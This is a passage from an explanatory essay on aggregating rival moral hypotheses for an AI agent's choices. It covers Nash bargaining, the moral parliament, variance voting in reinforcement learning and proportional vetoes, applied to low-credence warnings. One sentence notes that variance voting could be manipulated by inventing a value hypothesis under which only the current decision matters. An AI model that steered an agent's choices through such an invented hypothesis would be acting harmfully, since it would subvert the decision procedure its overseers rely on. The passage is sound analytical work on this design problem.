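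In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so somebody has to choose this point. The next table shows what the formula selects in the running example for several disagreement points.

| Disagreement point | Ambitious | Modest | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
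| The lowest score on each hypothesis | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.16% |
| A random draw of each hypothesis's favourite action, by credence | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Waiting | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Waiting, with H4 excluded | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the disagreement point is waiting, H4 has a veto at any credence above zero, because any chance of acting is worse than waiting according to H4. If the disagreement point is the lowest score on each hypothesis, H4 has almost no influence, and H3 gets only a small chance of a safer action. The choice of disagreement point matters more here than whether the credence is 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

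### When a small party can win

A low-credence hypothesis can have more influence on a choice when acting on it is only slightly worse according to the other hypotheses. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. Letting two die and funding extinction prevention scores 9 on both theories, on scales from −10 to 10.

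Under this compromise, the utilitarian theory loses one point out of 20, or 5 per cent of its range. With the lowest scores as the disagreement point, the formula selects the compromise with certainty if the common-sense theory has a credence of between 5 and 95 per cent. Below 5 per cent, it selects a lottery between the compromise and what the utilitarian theory would prefer Jenny to do. The chance of the compromise is then the credence divided by the share of its range that the utilitarian theory would lose. At a credence of 2.9 per cent, the chance is 58 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, it is 2 per cent.

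The same calculation explains H3's poor result. The modest action loses about 39 per cent of the range under H1 and H2, and 0.029 divided by 0.39 is about 7 per cent. A warning with a credence of 3 per cent is therefore certain to change the choice only when avoiding the danger means losing less than about 3 per cent of the range under the favoured hypotheses. This rule is sensible for precautions that sacrifice little, but it will usually reject those that sacrifice a moderate amount, however terrible the danger.

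Bargaining can also give theories with low credence too much power. Suppose the leading theory would lose 10 points by conceding but more than 1,000 if bargaining broke down. The concession is then less than 1 per cent of what it has at stake, so a theory with a credence of 1 per cent can determine the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than the expected-value rule but is not immune to it.

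Jenny's result also depends on her deciding both questions together. If she bargains over each one separately, neither theory has anything to trade. A common-sense theory with 2.9 per cent credence then has a 2.9 per cent chance of preventing the killing, instead of 58 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

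The lotteries are another problem. If a donor is torn between two charities and the benefits are proportional to the money, the formula rates splitting the money and flipping a weighted coin to give one charity all of it as equally good. Most people who want to split their donations would be less happy with the coin. The difference is more serious for H3, because a 7 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster is little protection. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer an average of suitably rescaled scores. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses the more attractive case in which a philanthropist divides the money in proportion to credence, but an agent cannot divide an irreversible action this way.

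People seem to like the compromises that the Nash formula produces. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to choose between health proposals that would benefit three groups by different amounts. A proposal that saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 has a higher total than one that saves each group $51, but a much lower product. When the total and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the higher product. This is weaker evidence about value hypotheses, because the three groups all exist and each has a claim to a share, whereas at most one of several rival hypotheses is correct.

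### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and called the idea a metaphor that was probably not exactly right. Newberry and Ord develop it further. Their delegates negotiate believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make deals with a small minority, since they believe every vote for a bad option makes it more likely to win. After the negotiation, the option with the most votes actually wins, so the agent never has to act on an unpopular option picked by chance.

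In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, and 30 care about vertebrates and prefer the clams. Another 20 object only to pork, and the last 10 care about all animals, including clams. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and the 10 who care about clams have a strong incentive to bargain.

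In the running example, we can give H1 600 of the 1,000 delegates, H2 370, H3 29 and H4 1. The 29 delegates for H3 can offer the majority little in a single decision. If all of them promised to support the ambitious action, they would raise its chance of being chosen by 2.9 percentage points, but the majority would lose more than a third of what it has at stake if the parliament chose the modest action. The parliament would therefore choose the ambitious action.

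If the parliament considers many decisions together, the minority can trade votes. H3's delegates could win this decision by giving the majority their votes in about 14 others that matter about as much to the majority and in which they would otherwise have opposed it. H4's single delegate would have to do so in nearly 1,000. The parliament can therefore act on the 3 per cent warning and ignore the 0.1 per cent one without comparing scores between hypotheses. Newberry and Ord accept that bundling decisions this way makes the calculation much harder. If the parliament instead takes decisions one at a time, its choices can be cyclical, or it can make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another series it could have made.

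### Voting in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) was an early demonstration of such ideas in software. An agent acts in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where it can let a runaway trolley hit several people or intervene and harm someone else. The agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts every harm, and a deontological theory, which counts only harms the agent causes.

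Their first method, Nash voting, treats each theory as a separate learner with a fixed number of votes, which the agent multiplies by the theory's credence. It is named after Nash equilibrium and does not use the bargaining formula. In a single trolley problem, both learners put all their votes on their favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track, and a low-credence warning would have had no effect. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the learners saved votes if little was at stake in the first, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

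Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. When more than two people were in danger, diverting the trolley ranked second under both theories, but Nash voting almost never selected it. It occasionally did when the learners were trained without knowing which theory they were voting against.

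The second method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and then takes the credence-weighted average. It selected the compromise and was sensitive to the number of people in danger, but it was also sensitive to the addition of a "doomsday" button that neither theory would recommend pressing. The button scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so including it in the standard deviation shrank the utilitarian theory's other preferences more. If we calculate the standard deviation within a single decision with ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 50 to about 77 per cent when we add the button.

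Ecoffet and Lehman calculate the variance across all the situations the agent meets, which can give more weight to a warning that rarely applies. In the running example, variance voting selects the ambitious action when the variance is calculated within the single decision. Suppose instead that H1 and H2 have similar stakes in every decision, while H3 has stakes in only one decision out of N and is indifferent in the rest. H3's standard deviation is then smaller by a factor of √N, so its vote in that one decision is √N times stronger. The choice changes to the modest action once N exceeds about 216. For H4 to make the agent wait, N would have to be about 1.2 million, and for a hypothesis like H4 with a credence of one in a million, N would have to be over a trillion.

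Variance voting across many decisions therefore does well on both questions, provided H3's danger is rare. Its weakness is that it gives a hypothesis the most influence over a decision when hardly anything else matters under that hypothesis. A warning about a constant danger gets no such boost, but someone who wanted to influence the agent could get it by inventing a value hypothesis under which only the decision at hand matters.

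*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) limits a theory's influence in a different way, by letting its weight depend on the action being evaluated. In the paper's example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either one patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The robot has too little time to predict whether the insulin will be needed, so it gives the utilitarian theory less weight when evaluating whether to save the insulin. The same method could reduce H4's weight wherever its predictions are unreliable.

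However, Szabo and Modgil show that an agent with such weights can reject an action that every theory prefers. Suppose one theory scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, and another scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the first theory has a weight of 9 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, and the second has the rest, A averages about 2.7 and B averages 5. They do not think this is necessarily a mistake, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

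Alamdari and colleagues adapt a voting principle called the proportional veto core, under which x per cent of the parties can block x per cent of the options. If we use credences as party sizes, H3 could block the 2.9 per cent of policies that are worst under H3, while H4 could block only 0.1 per cent. This requires a ranking of the policies under each hypothesis, but no common scale. The veto would prevent the disaster in H3 if fewer than 2.9 per cent of policies lead to it, but not if dangerous policies are common. Because the possible policies form a continuum, Alamdari and colleagues measure these shares by volume, in a space whose coordinates represent how often a policy takes each action in each state. Describing the states or actions differently may therefore change how much H3 can block.
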